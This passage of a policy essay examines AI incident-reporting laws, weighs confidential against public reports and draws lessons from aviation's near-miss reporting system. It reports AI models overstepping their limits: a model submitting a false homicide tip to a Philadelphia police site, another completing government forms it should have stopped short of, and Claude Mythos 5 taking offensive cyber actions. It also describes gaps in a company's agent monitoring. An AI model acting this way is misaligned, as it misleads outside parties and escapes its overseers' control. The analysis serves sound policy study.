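The state penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and they are small for companies of that size. A first fine could never exceed 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face these penalties. Only the attorney general can sue.

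The bigger weakness is that SB 53 gives California's office no power of its own to inspect a developer or demand its logs. The office must review the reports it receives, but a developer that hides an incident can be penalized only if someone else finds out. Mackenzie Arnold, US policy director at LawAI, a research institute on AI law, said at an August 2026 event on these failures that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient." Arnold called for mandatory reporting backed by the ability to investigate serious incidents.

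### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police ask for help with old homicides. Claude filled out the site's form and indicated that it might have information about one of the killings (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

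The false homicide tip was marked as spam. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published a report two days later. The report also disclosed that a model had submitted forms on an unnamed government site when it should have stopped before the last step. Anthropic called the effects of such incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

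The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." They learned of the tip 81 days after Claude sent it.

No law appears to have required Anthropic to tell anyone. SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and the tip fits none of its four categories. Nobody died or was injured, nobody stole the model's weights, and the false tip caused nowhere near a billion dollars of damage. The deception clause covers a model that deceives its own developer, whereas Claude misled the police. Haiku 4.5 may also not have been trained with enough computing power to count as a frontier model. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the answer would be the same in January. The EU's reporting duty wouldn't apply either, because the tip caused none of the serious harms on its list. Nor would a data breach law, since nobody's personal data leaked.

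The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed came closer to covering the tip. It counted a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The tip would probably have failed that condition too, but a developer would have had to consider whether it did. The amendment replaced this text with California's definition.

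If a detective had believed the tip, police could have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person, and the incident would still have fallen outside all three state laws unless someone got hurt. The threshold is high for sensible reasons. The legislators were worried about catastrophes, and too many trivial reports would make the serious ones hard to find, as happened to police who receive reports of abuse images.

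A narrower duty to notify the person or organization affected by a developer's model would have covered this case without lowering that bar. None of the state laws imposes this duty, though data breach laws similarly require a company to tell the people whose data it exposed. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to notify the Philadelphia police promptly once it knew about the tip, but would not have had to tell the state.

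Even that duty would start only when the company discovered the failure, so a developer that checks its logs once a year could comply and still tell the police eleven months after the failure happened.

### What outsiders can find

Self-reporting can reveal events that no outsider would come across. Anthropic found four incidents in 141,006 test runs, about one in 35,000. An outside auditor who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 3% chance of seeing any of the four. Finding events this rare requires searching all the runs, and the company is in the best position to do that.

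A company that reports its own failures also decides what to look for and how serious the results are. Anthropic judged that Claude's actions in the cybersecurity incidents, though misaligned, stayed "within a narrow scope," and noted that Claude had never tried to hide evidence. It also reported that when its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. Anthropic released the transcript so that others could analyze it. A less forthcoming company could have published only the reassuring findings, and nobody outside would have known.

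Outsiders with access to a company's systems can find weaknesses before anything goes wrong. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its AI agents. Two outside researchers had tested the system for three weeks. OpenAI now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

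No incident law would have produced that finding, because a gap in monitoring is a weakness and not an event. The gap also limits self-reporting, since a company can't report what its monitoring misses.

Outside access has limits. METR's researchers were there because OpenAI let them in, and they examined the system as it stood on July 21. Access may soon become more routine. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outsiders at most laboratories can still only ask, warn or publish, and can't stop anything.

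The two methods would work better together. Evaluators with permanent access could read the list of events that a developer reviewed and decided not to report. This would test the company's judgment where it has the strongest reason to be lenient, much as an outside body could review the threats that OpenAI's reviewers dismiss. Illinois could require this check by extending its audits to the section on incident reports.

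### Confidential reports or public ones

Engineers will probably write more guarded incident reports if they expect journalists or plaintiffs' lawyers to read them. This argument for keeping reports confidential is strongest for near misses, because nobody outside the company would know about them without a report.

Security is another reason for confidentiality, because a detailed account of how a model got past its controls could help someone do the same with a different model before other developers have fixed the flaw. Confidential reports can also help developers learn from each other. The Anthropic incidents happened in a test environment run by an outside company, so that company's other customers may have had the same problem, and a regulator could have warned them privately. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have already agreed to share information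 about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use the agreement.

The state laws keep incident reports from the public to encourage candor, but companies still have reason to hold back because officials who can sue them may see the reports. Illinois sends each report straight to its attorney general, and the New York office that receives reports must consider passing them to that state's attorney general. A frank account of an incident might show that the developer broke its own safety framework, which is itself a violation, so a careful company lawyer would keep the report short. The laws require little more than a date, the reason the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement."

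Anthropic's review is the best evidence for making incident reports public. Anthropic searched its test runs because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A confidential report to an office in Sacramento would not have prompted that search, and two of the organizations that Claude broke into might still not know. Publication also lets people who would never see a government file study an incident. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly devoted its first brief to OpenAI's breach and concluded that stopping this one gives no assurance about more capable systems.

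Public pressure can also lead companies to fix problems that the law doesn't require them to fix. Technology companies fixed their useless reports of abuse images within months of a senator naming the companies. Colleges' misleading crime figures under the Clery Act suggest that publishing totals alone is less effective, because readers can't check the totals against the cases.

But publicity can punish the wrong company. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) covered an incident that the public knows about because Anthropic disclosed it. A developer whose model had done the same thing, but which had never checked, would have gotten no headlines. If bad press falls mainly on companies that search their logs, they have a reason to search less. A developer has some self-interested reasons to report a threatening user to the police, but its interests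 mostly favor silence about its own failures. A duty to publish failures would therefore need to come with a duty to search for them, or outsiders would need to be able to search.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Describing a security flaw is dangerous before anyone has fixed it and usually much less dangerous a year later. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor read the full record of each important decision while the public reads a summary, with a stated reason and time limit for anything withheld. California could apply the same idea to incidents by releasing each report after, say, six months. The office would have to justify any redactions, and the report on a false homicide tip would need almost none.

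### How aviation separates reporting from punishment

Supporters of confidential reporting often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after a similar misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach those at TWA.

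The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first tried to collect reports of near misses itself. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish them, to take over.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls to NASA, which removes the names, publishes many of the reports in a searchable database and alerts the FAA and the industry to hazards. The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension even if the FAA learns of it another way. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents at once, and the Board, which can't punish anyone, investigates and publishes what it finds.

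In aviation, confidential reports lead to public lessons, and fatal accidents lead to public investigations. California publishes only a yearly summary of the confidential AI reports it receives and has no body whose job is to investigate. A system closer to aviation's would send reports of near misses to an agency without enforcement powers, which would publish each account with the names removed. Serious incidents would go to investigators who can demand logs and must publish their conclusions.

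Aviation's reporting system would not carry over fully to AI. Hundreds of thousands of people in aviation might file a report, so a nameless account of a missed altitude is hard to trace. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and readers would often guess which one an account described. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, in aviation or in AI, because nobody knows how many people don't report.

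The protection also goes to individuals, so a pilot benefits personally from reporting and doesn't need the airline's agreement. The nearest equivalent in an AI company is an engineer who notices something odd in the logs. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who speak up, but only if their job involves the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who spotted the Philadelphia tip in July would probably not have qualified.

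That engineer could have tried the state's online portal, which is open to the public as well as developers, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But the portal is for reports of critical safety incidents, and the tip was not one. The law also lets Cal OES decide whether to review reports from the public.
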